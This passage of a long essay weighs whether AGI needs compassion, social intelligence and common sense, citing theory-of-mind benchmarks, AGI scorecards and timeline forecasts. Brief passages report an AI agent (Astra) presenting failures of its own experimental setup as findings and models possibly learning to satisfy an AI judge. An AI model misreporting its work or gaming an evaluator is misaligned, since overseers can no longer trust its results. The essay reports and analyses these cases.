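The thesis is only about what is possible, so training could still make some goals much more likely than others. Developers train language models to be helpful, and the models' knowledge and goals aren't cleanly separate. But the claim that AGI needs compassion is false if even one exception is possible. Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently rational being would see that suffering matters and want to relieve it. That might be true of some superhuman mind, but psychopaths show that it isn't true at the human level, which is all that AGI requires. Others argue that a farsighted system would cooperate because it would benefit. That might hold, but only while its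 partners had something to offer.

Mason cites Hume as an inspiration, but Hume is usually on the other side of this argument. He held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. If so, an intelligent agent needs some passion in order to act, but being rational doesn't require that passion to be kind.

A better defense of Mason would appeal to child development. A baby with no interest in people might never learn enough from them to become a competent adult, so that interest may have been necessary for human intelligence to develop. Language models did without it by learning from text that such adults had written.

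There is also some evidence for a weaker claim, that training a model to do what people want makes it more useful. In 2022 OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human feedback to follow instructions, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This training had helped users more than making the model a hundred times larger did. Following instructions isn't the same as compassion, but a developer who worked only on ability would have missed this improvement.

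### If common sense were enough

Mason's claim also conflicts with the idea that common sense is AI-complete. Write C(x) for "x solves commonsense tasks at human level", G(x) for "x is an AGI" and K(x) for "x is compassionate". The completeness claim and the claim that AGI needs compassion are then

C(x) ⇒ G(x)
G(x) ⇒ K(x)

and together they imply

C(x) ⇒ K(x)

Mason says that human-level AI needs much more than common sense, so a system could have full common sense and still fall short. This contradicts the completeness claim, which implies that any system with full common sense would already be compassionate.

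Someone could accept both claims by defining compassion as skill at reading feelings and counting that skill as part of common sense. Compassion would then be necessary, but not an additional requirement. If compassion instead means a motive to help, it isn't part of common sense, because a psychopath can have plenty of common sense without it. Since the psychopath is also generally intelligent, the claim that AGI needs compassion is the one that fails.

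### Hinton's maternal instincts

The best-known recent call for caring machines came from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks. Hinton has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that technology companies were wrong to think people could stay dominant over much smarter machines. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, so he proposed that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. He admitted that he did not know how to do this.

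Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, told CNN this was the wrong way to frame the problem. She wants "human-centered AI" that preserves people's dignity and agency, and people in the position of a baby would not have much agency.

Both of them were talking about safety. Hinton's worry makes sense only if machines can become more intelligent than people without caring about them, so anyone who shares it must reject the view that intelligence requires compassion. Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, similarly argues that a built-in motive to increase others' rewards could counteract any tendency in a model to put itself first. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, also treat boundless care, an idea they take from Doctor and colleagues, as a way to make AI safe. They asked GPT-4o to reflect on this and three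 other Buddhist principles, and its score improved on AILuminate, a test of how safely models respond to hazardous requests. This is evidence that such prompts can make a model behave better, but AILuminate was not designed to measure whether they make it more capable.

A mother's concern for her child is also hard to remove, and Hinton's plan requires the same of machines' concern for people. He said in 2025 that most caring machines would not want to lose their maternal instinct because they would not want us to die. By October 2026 he was less sure. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that he questioned at a science festival in Tenerife whether the instinct would last in systems that can rewrite their own code.

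## False-belief tests and the case for social intelligence

Many people who doubt that AGI needs compassion still think it needs social intelligence, because they regard dealing with other people as the hardest thing human minds do. The psychologist Humphrey (1976) went further in *The social function of intellect* and argued that high intelligence evolved for dealing with other people.

### Why apes are so clever

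Humphrey was puzzled that apes could solve hard reasoning problems in laboratories when he had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full reasoning powers on a practical problem. He had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, where food was plentiful and predators were few, and thought they led by far the simplest lives of any animal in the forest. Chimpanzees do fish for termites with sticks, but they learn the technique by copying others or by trial and error, neither of which takes much original thought.

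Humphrey argued that apes need their intelligence to deal with each other. In his reading, Robinson Crusoe's life got really difficult when Man Friday arrived. An ape does best if it helps keep its group together while getting the better of the others in it, and the others are trying to do the same. Like a chess player, it has to plan several moves ahead against opponents who change their tactics. If the animals that do this well leave more offspring, each generation faces cleverer rivals than the last and needs more intelligence to compete with them.

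This predicts that species with more complicated societies will be more intelligent. Humphrey admitted that wolves and orangutans might be exceptions, and that nobody had an agreed way to measure either quantity. In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar used two things that researchers could measure, the typical size of a species' groups, N, and the ratio R of the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) to the rest of the brain. Across 38 genera of primates, he found roughly

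log₁₀ N = 0.093 + 3.389 log₁₀ R

For humans, R is about 4.1, which predicts a group size of 148. This is the origin of "Dunbar's number". Later studies have weakened the case. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. In 2021 Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues redid Dunbar's calculation with newer methods and got ranges for human group size as wide as 4 to 520.

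A 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues supports the idea better. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical tasks, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right and the orangutans got 59%. On social tasks, the children got about 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. In one social task, an experimenter showed how to get a treat out of a plastic tube. The children copied the method, while the apes tended to try to break the tube or bite it open.

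The apes may have been at a disadvantage because they had to learn from human testers. Even so, the result suggests that toddlers understand objects about as well as chimpanzees do, and that people later surpass them by learning from each other.

### From evolution to machines

None of this shows that a machine needs social intelligence. Humphrey's theory is about why intelligence benefited our ancestors, and an ability can become useful beyond its original purpose. People in Mesopotamia developed writing largely to keep accounts, but a novelist doesn't have to know bookkeeping. Humphrey thought that the intelligence that evolved for dealing with people went on to produce philosophy and science. If the same ability serves both purposes, some other pressure might also have produced it. Developers put very different pressures on their models, rewarding them for predicting text and for writing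 code that passes tests.

Herrmann's result has a similar limit. Children need social skill to learn what other people know, whereas a language model learns much of it by training on text.

Humphrey suspected that social habits of thought lead people astray. A gambler who keeps betting on red after a run of losses acts as if the roulette wheel were a person who would eventually give in. A machine that had not evolved among other minds might avoid this mistake. However, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) points out that language models pick up human biases from what people write.

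Humphrey ended his essay by calling for a laboratory test of social skill. The subject could reach its goal only by adapting to a situation that its own behavior kept changing, and its partner might be a computer-controlled "social robot". He expected the test to measure high-level intelligence as well. Researchers have since built similar tests for AI, but they started with simpler ones.

### A bag of popcorn

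In a false-belief test, the task is to work out what someone believes when they are wrong about the facts. In one item that researchers have given to language models, a bag is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. She reads the label. The question is what she believes is in the bag.

The right answer is chocolate. Anyone who says "popcorn" has reported what is in the bag instead of what Sam thinks is in it. If the label were accurate, both ways of answering would give the same result, so the test works only if Sam's belief is false. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first such test for children in 1983, and most children pass at age four or five.

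In February 2023 the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass false-belief tests too, and suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of learning language. In the version he published in 2024, he gave 11 models 40 tasks. Each task came in eight versions, some with characters whose beliefs were true, and a model got credit only if it answered all eight correctly. The oldest models solved none. The best models of the GPT-3.5 generation solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies.

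Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied to Kosinski's first version within weeks. He changed the test items in small ways that any person would notice. In one item, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it was full of chocolate. It made the same mistake when Sam couldn't read the label and when she had filled the bag herself.

The obvious explanation is that the model had learned the standard answer to a famous kind of question. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work that traces many of these errors to weak world models. A model that doesn't connect "transparent" with being able to see inside the bag will get Sam's belief wrong, however well it reasons about beliefs. The same account adds that models trained only on language have never been shown a transparent bag. That is true, but people have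 written a great deal about looking through glass, and the leading models now train on images as well.

In a larger study published in 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tests of false beliefs, hints, irony, misleading behavior and faux pas, and compared the results with those of 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on everything except faux pas, in which a character says something hurtful without realizing it, such as calling a friend's curtains horrible when she has just bought them. GPT-4 identified the remark as hurtful but did not say whether the speaker had known the curtains were new. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it chose correctly. Llama 2 beat people on this test, but only because it tended to say that the speaker hadn't known, whatever the story.

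These results are now out of date. Song and colleagues report that GPT-3 largely failed theory-of-mind tests, while GPT-4o and o1-mini could solve many of the standard ones, though small changes to the tests still caused errors. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories in which it is especially hard to track who believes what. GPT-4o did very badly on these stories, but extra training on such stories raised accuracy by about 27 points, so the task is not beyond a language model.

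### Mary and the moldy chips

Knowing what someone thinks is of little use unless it helps you predict what they will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can do both, using 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked the models whether Mary is aware of the mold, and whether she will pay for the chips or report them. They also told the models that she had paid, and asked whether that was reasonable. Language models drafted 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept those that three people had approved in every respect.

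| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 93.5% | 35.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0% | 40.6% | 22.3% |

A model guessing at random would score about 50%. These models scored far lower because they regularly predicted that Mary would report mold she couldn't have known about. Yet all except GPT-3.5 usually answered the first question correctly, saying that she wasn't aware of the mold.

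Bigger models did better but showed the same pattern. GPT-5, which Gu and colleagues added in a later version of the paper, scored above 95% on awareness but at least 30 points lower on behavior. Only o1-preview scored above 80% on behavior, with 84.1%. When the researchers reminded GPT-4o of its answer about Mary's awareness and prompted it to think about her state of mind, its behavior score rose from 49.5% to 93.5%. GPT-4o had the knowledge but didn't use it without prompting, much like the models that recommended walking to the car wash.

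The question about reasonableness is a weaker test, because someone who has just read about the mold might take it to mean "Was it a good idea to buy those chips?" But people answer the three kinds of question more consistently than models do, so ambiguity is probably not the whole explanation.

### Telling a partner what it needs to know

Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, moved the problem into a simulated house where several AI agents have to finish a job together. Each agent has private information, and the rules may keep it out of some rooms or limit how many messages it can send. Suppose agent A puts a bowl on a table, and agent B, in another room, has to confirm that it is there. Write K for "knows". The team then needs

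K_B(bowl on table)

and A should spend a message on B only if it has worked out that B doesn't know yet. If agent C has to verify that B knows, the condition becomes K_C(K_B(bowl on table)). The researchers recorded whether the agents got the job done, and separately asked them at the end what the others knew.

They also checked that the difficulty came from what the agents knew about each other. They had agents try each task with all private information shared, and rejected any task the agents still failed. Trouble handling simulated objects therefore doesn't explain the results.

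On the hard tasks, none of the seven models finished any job in all three attempts, although on average they answered 45% of the questions about beliefs correctly. Putting those two figures side by side exaggerates the gap. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts will succeed three times running on about one task in 8,000 (0.05³), so a score of zero was almost certain. Success rates per attempt make a fairer comparison:

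| Model | Standard tasks: job done | Standard tasks: belief questions | Hard tasks: job done | Hard tasks: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the standard tasks, the Gemini models finished the job more often than they answered the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. On the hard tasks, all four models were much worse at finishing the job than at answering the questions, but the researchers created those tasks in a way that favors failure. A coding agent wrote them after seeing examples, 90% of which models such as GPT-5.4 had failed. For the standard set, that share was 80%. The hard tasks therefore show that models can report a partner's beliefs and still not act on them, but they don't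 measure how often this happens in ordinary work.

The mistakes resemble ones people make in offices. Juneja and colleagues examined a sample of failures by hand and attributed 93% to poor coordination, such as withholding information a partner needed or ignoring what the partner couldn't do.

### Conversations with a hidden motive

SOTOPIA, which Xuhui Zhou and colleagues released in 2023, comes closer to the test Humphrey wanted. Two characters with private goals hold a conversation. One might want to borrow money while the other wants to refuse without losing a friend. A judge scores how far each character achieved its goal and how the conversation affected their relationship. On the hardest scenarios, GPT-4 reached its goals less often than people did. By 2025 researchers had used reinforcement learning to train a model that scored 7.17 out of 10 on those scenarios. But the judge is a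 language model, as *OdysSim* (2026) records in its list of social tests, so a model may be learning partly to produce what the judge scores highly.

Text also leaves out faces. *Can Agents Read the Room?* (2026) presents a test with pictures, built from 240 scenes in the first season of *Friends*. Each character starts with an emotion, a facial expression and a posture. The scripts are probably in the models' training data, which would be a reason to distrust a high score.

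A test doesn't need a judge if the right answers are fixed in advance. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), agents negotiate over several issues, and the researchers know what each side wants. Suppose a tenant cares most about the moving date, but the landlord says afterward that she cares most about the rent. She may have correctly predicted his answer, even though he is wrong. Agents correctly predicted what their partner would say about them 72.5% of the time, but the partner was right only 51.2% of the time. The agents followed the conversation much better than they inferred each other's priorities, and a transcript of a smooth negotiation would not reveal the difference.

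Google Research's *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (November 2026) describes a test of how well AI assistants answer questions about a third person, which people now ask them every day. One simulated character has a secret motive. For example, a colleague might seem to be picking on someone while trying to help. A second character, who plays the user, interacts with the first and then describes the interaction to an AI assistant, which has to work out the motive.

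The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *AI越聊越懂你，还是越聊越迎合你？* that 12 models judged motives much better when they could see the whole interaction than when they had only the user's account, and did worse still when the user was biased. Longer conversations didn't necessarily help, because the models tended to stick to what they had already said. People can also be misled when they hear only one side of a quarrel, so part of the drop isn't specific to AI. But the models often needed more detail than people did to reach the right answer.

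### Fifty agents in Minecraft

Groups of people seem to work better when their members are good at reading each other's emotions. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in small groups. A group's performance across a range of tasks was more closely related to its members' skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes than to their average intelligence, though other researchers have since questioned the statistics. If the same is true of AI, agents with weak social skills should work poorly in teams.

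Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes one such team. Fifty GPT-6.1 Sol agents spent three hours in Minecraft with instructions to build a thriving civilization. Within 90 seconds they had cut down nearly every tree within reach. Ada became the leader only because she was at the top of the directory, and the others wrote to her for approval. They drew up rules, issued permits and appointed officials, and spent the run in crowded shelters rationing scarce food. They sent about 5,900 messages, an average of 118 each.

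This was a single run, and fifty human strangers might not have thrived either. Kozobarich gives a similar caution in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, calling the AI Village a field site rather than a controlled experiment. Its 27 agents work eight hours a day on goals such as opening merchandise stores.

Y Combinator also mentions more successful AI teams, swarms of a thousand agents that had recently solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. They probably did better because an agent can check another agent's proof without knowing what that agent believes or wants. Members of a settlement that is short of food have no such check and have to agree on who does what. Good teamwork on mathematics is therefore a poor measure of social intelligence, but it shows that AI teams can accomplish a great deal without much of it.

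Mixed teams of people and AI have a poorer record. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in making decisions, while teams that created content tended to gain. Nearly all the experiments used systems far weaker than today's. But a stronger system would not necessarily help, because teams gained when the person alone outperformed the AI and lost when the AI alone outperformed the person.

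### Where social intelligence belongs

Davis's definition of common sense includes most social understanding, and the test items support treating the two together. For example, you can't work out what Mary knows about the chips without knowing that nobody can see into a closed can.

Other researchers consider social intelligence a separate requirement. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher compares the brain to a Swiss Army knife, with different tools for different jobs. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* extends the comparison, calling language models a great corkscrew and saying they lack a tool for social judgment. But the article discusses older models, and a machine does not have to divide up its work as the brain does.

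Investors have backed a practical version of this view. Humans&, a new laboratory in California, aims to train models to collaborate better with people. Goodwin (2026), its law firm, reports that it raised over $500 million in its first round, at a valuation of about $4.5 billion. Noah Goodman, one of its founders, co-authored the survey of reasoning failures by Song and colleagues. He has a financial interest in the idea that ordinary training leaves models socially weak, though the survey rests on other people's experiments. The company could also succeed even if the view is wrong, since customers would pay for a better collaborator whether or not later models would have acquired the skill anyway.

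The remaining possibility is that social intelligence comes with general ability. The rise in false-belief scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is some evidence for this, because developers were trying to build better language models in general, not to teach them to track people's beliefs. But it also depends on what the models are trained on. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes how researchers traced a language model's social reasoning back to its training data and found that writing about people with plenty of dialogue had an outsized influence. A model trained only on mathematics and code would presumably be worse at social reasoning, even if it was very good at mathematics and code.

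Broad training seems to have given models the knowledge part of social intelligence. Their ability to act on that knowledge has lagged behind, which is the best evidence that social intelligence is a separate requirement. But the same lag appears in questions about cars and tires, which don't involve anyone's beliefs, so it may be a general weakness that also causes problems in social situations. If future models stop overlooking unstated conditions but still don't tell partners things they need to know, the case for special social training will be much stronger.

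### A great scientist who misreads people

A system that is bad at calming an angry customer or noticing that a student is lost is not an AGI, even if it makes scientific discoveries that no person could. An AGI has to match people across the whole range of mental tasks, which includes these two.

A brilliant physicist with the same weaknesses would still have general intelligence, but nobody expects one physicist to be able to do every job. AGI is a standard for a system that could, so these weaknesses would disqualify a machine. The machine should still only have to do as well as ordinary people. Most of us occasionally misread an email or believe a friend's unfair account of a quarrel, and a machine that did so about as often would meet the requirement. AGI scorecards differ in how much weight they give social skill, so the same system could score differently on two of them.

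A system that lacked social intelligence could change science enormously even if it didn't meet the definition of AGI. Proving theorems takes hardly any social skill. Running a medical trial takes more, since somebody has to persuade patients to enroll and notice when they have quietly stopped taking the drug, but people could do that part while the system designed the drug. Anyone who waited for AGI before preparing for such changes would therefore start too late.

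## AGI definitions, forecasts and the weight they give to common sense

In October 2025 a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published a scorecard for AGI that gives common sense 2 points out of 100. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), the paper that presents the scorecard, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". A system needs all 100 points to qualify as AGI.

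Hendrycks and colleagues based the scorecard on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by finding which abilities tend to go together in a century of test results. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning, and divides those into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad areas and gave each 10 points.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
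|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

### Two points for common sense

Common sense comes under general knowledge, next to science and history. To get the 2 points, a system must score over 85% on PIQA, a test of choosing which of two ways of doing a household task would work, and over 80% on a test of judging whether everyday actions are wrong. There is no partial credit. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks, so by this measure common sense stopped being a bottleneck in 2023. But GPT-5 still got the car wash question wrong three times out of ten.

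Theory of mind is worth another 2 points, under reasoning. GPT-4 got neither point and GPT-5 got both. The published example is the story of Mary and the moldy chips, and the only question is whether she is aware of the mold. Models do much better on that question than on predicting what she will do. Winograd schemas count toward a single point for reading, and a score above 85% on WinoGrande is strong evidence for awarding it.

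None of the 43 points GPT-5 is missing are for common sense or theory of mind. Ten are for storing long-term memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues call perhaps the most significant bottleneck, and seven are for speed.

A system needs every point to count as an AGI, so even abilities with a small weight are required. But their small weight makes the total a poor guide to how close a system is. In principle, a system with no common sense and no theory of mind could score 96. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem with a similar example, a system that scores 90 but can't store any memories. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

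*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also points out that the definition doesn't settle whether a system passes if it succeeds only when prompted. This could decide whether a system passes on social reasoning, since reminders nearly doubled GPT-4o's score on predicting Mary's behavior.

The scorecard leaves out movement and touch, although the underlying theory includes them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad human abilities from one version of the theory, including touch, smell, awareness of body movement and physical coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and motors, but they do give a point for moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately.

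### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, presents a rival framework with ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The framework does not weight the faculties, and the paper gives scores only for three invented models.

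| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 2 points out of 100 | Part of memory and of problem solving |
| Theory of mind | 2 points | Part of social cognition |
| Cooperation and negotiation | No separate points | Part of social cognition |
| Motor control | Left out | Part of generation |
| Touch | Left out | Mentioned, but not covered in detail |
| Metacognition | No separate points | One of the ten faculties |
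| Values and willingness to take risks | Left out | Outside the ten, for separate testing |

Burnell and colleagues list common sense twice because they separate knowing everyday facts from solving everyday problems with them. The car wash failures show why this distinction is useful. A model that can state that the car has to be at the car wash, but still recommends walking there, would do well on the memory part and badly on the problem-solving part.

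They propose comparing each system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system that scored below the median person on any faculty would have a significant weakness, however well it did on the others. Social cognition therefore matters far more here than in the other scorecard, where poor social skills lower the total by only a few points. But weak common sense could still go unnoticed. If testers simply averaged all the memory tasks, excellent legal and medical knowledge could offset a poor grasp of everyday facts.

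The ten faculties do not include compassion as a motive, because they cover what a system can do. Burnell and colleagues treat a system's values and tendencies separately, and want researchers to measure those too. This fits the conclusion that a psychopath can have general intelligence.

The framework was not ready to use when it came out. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a DeepMind contest to fill such gaps.

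### Knowing when to doubt yourself

In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues argue that current AI particularly lacks metacognition, which is knowledge of your own thinking and the ability to monitor and control it. You use metacognition when you notice that you have read a page without taking anything in, and go back. Johnson and Karimi's co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, and Melanie Mitchell.

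They start from human wisdom, which they define as a set of strategies for problems that analysis can't solve. Some strategies address the problem itself, such as a rule of thumb to do nothing when an action might cause harm. Metacognitive strategies help people judge whether such a rule suits the situation, and include admitting what you don't know, considering other people's perspectives and adapting to the context. A doctor who always followed the do-nothing rule would let some patients die, so she also has to judge when it applies.

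The article presents no experiment, but tests by the research group Epoch AI offer some support for its argument. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. Astra set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, whereas a careful researcher would have suspected the setup first.

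Metacognition still depends on common sense. In Astra's case, it would have required the knowledge that 22% was suspiciously high and that a small budget could cause it. In the car wash example, telling a model to check its answer helps only if the check brings up the fact that the car has to be there.

Johnson and colleagues also expect wise AI to be safer and more cooperative. Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom* quotes Johnson comparing AI to "a child genius" that still needs wisdom from its human parents. But metacognition alone doesn't make a system kind, since it would help a con artist too.

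### How requirements change a forecast

Every requirement in a definition of AGI can delay the forecast date. Suppose a forecaster thinks that by some date common sense has a 0.9 chance of reaching human level, social skill has a 0.8 chance and physical skill has a 0.5 chance. These figures are invented. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are in place is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

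If the definition doesn't require physical skill, it is

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Two forecasters could therefore agree about everything that will happen and still differ by a factor of two in their forecasts of AGI. Dropping common sense from the definition instead would raise the forecast only from 0.36 to 0.40, because the forecaster already expects AI to have it. So an ability can be essential to AGI but have little effect on when AGI arrives.

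The three requirements are probably not independent, since a better general model may improve all of them at once. If they tended to be met together, the chance of meeting all three could be as high as 0.5, the chance of meeting the least likely one. If they tended to be met separately, it could be as low as 0.2. Multiplying the probabilities of many requirements as if they were independent can therefore make AGI look much less likely than it is.

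### How small errors add up

Long jobs need much greater reliability than single questions. Suppose an AI agent has to take 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result. Its chance of finishing correctly is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 if it gets each step right 99% of the time
0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90 if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time

A benchmark would show these two agents less than one point apart, but one usually fails and the other usually succeeds.

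Hidden constraints can have the same effect. If a job contains five of them and the agent misses each one 4% of the time, an error rate that looks negligible on a test of common sense, it will miss at least one about 18% of the time (1 − 0.96⁵), which could spoil the job.

These calculations assume that nobody fixes any mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten leaves as many unfixed as one that makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps and fixes none. This is the best practical argument for metacognition, which lets an agent notice its own mistakes.

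### What forecasters have counted as AGI

In 2020 the forecasting website Metaculus opened a question about when the first "weakly general" AI would appear. To qualify, a single system had to pass a typed Turing test, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, and score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas such as WinoGrande. It also had to be unified enough to do things like explain its answers, so four separate programs sharing a menu would not count.

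The forecasting question's common sense requirement was the first to look easy. UNICORN scored above 90% on WinoGrande in 2021, although it couldn't meet the other requirements. The question therefore required common sense in name, but a system much narrower than AGI could pass the test it used.

Another Metaculus question, about a stronger form of general AI, requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. For most of the time that both questions have been open, forecasters have expected this system to arrive several years after the weakly general one. The stronger question is also harder in other ways, so the robot task accounts for only part of the gap.

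Researchers have been more doubtful about the methods. In a survey that AAAI published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question wasn't about when AGI would arrive, though the result is often read as a forecast that it is far away. Someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2030 through a new method. It's also unclear what counts as scaling up. Developers have since improved models partly by training them to reason for longer and to use tools, which some respondents might have considered new approaches.

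Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) explains why AI forecasts have so often been too optimistic. She describes four fallacies:

- progress on narrow tasks is progress toward general intelligence
- what is easy for people is easy for machines
- words such as "understand" describe what programs really do
- intelligence is all in the brain, so a body doesn't matter

She ends by discussing common sense as a long-standing open problem.

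The warning about easy tasks has held up well, since machines can prove hard theorems but still can't reliably clear a table. The warning about narrow progress has held up less well, because predicting the next word looked like a narrow task in 2021, and training on it led to systems that write software, translate and explain jokes. Mitchell gave no date for AGI, so her paper is better read as a list of errors to look for in forecasts.

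### A forecast that starts with AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, avoids most of these requirements by forecasting when AI research will be automated. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It defines this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

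Their forecasts have changed quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, moved his median date for the automation of coding, an earlier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

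The main reason for the November change was an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR thought that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches

2⁰·⁸ ≈ 1.7

METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3. By the same arithmetic, AI's contribution could be from 1.2 to 2.4. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of 1.7 or more by November. That could mean the model was wrong, as the group concluded, but it is also a reason to doubt the estimate. Several simpler methods also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, though some use reports from the same company.

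None of these methods takes into account whether AI can comfort a child or load a dishwasher. AI researchers work on computers, where they read papers, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. An AI can do this work without physical skill or most social skills. If it speeds up research enough, it can help develop whatever is still missing, including better robots. The missing abilities then come after research is automated, so lacking them can't delay that automation.

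Invented figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose physical skill has a 0.3 chance of reaching human level by some date if people do the research, and a 0.8 chance if AI does. If AI has a 0.6 chance of taking over the research in time, the overall chance is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

which is twice the chance without automated research.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "recursive AI", which can do all AI research and development by itself, and note that strategically important kinds of AI can arrive before AGI.

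The route is still limited by the speed of physical work. Faster thinking doesn't speed up robot production by the same amount, and a robot that practices on real dishes can wash them only so fast. Lifland and colleagues describe AI that beats top experts at virtually everything as able to automate all white-collar work. That work includes negotiating contracts and managing unhappy employees, so such an AI would need social skills too.

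A forecast based on automated research may not depend on social or physical skill, but it still depends on everyday judgment, which is the hardest requirement to avoid. Somebody has to decide which experiments are worth running and notice when one has gone wrong, as Astra failed to do with its token budget.

### A famous conjecture and a cluttered chart

AI can already outdo experts at some research. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a suitable grid, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could make it grow much faster. The model proved that some arrangements can, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

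OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test.

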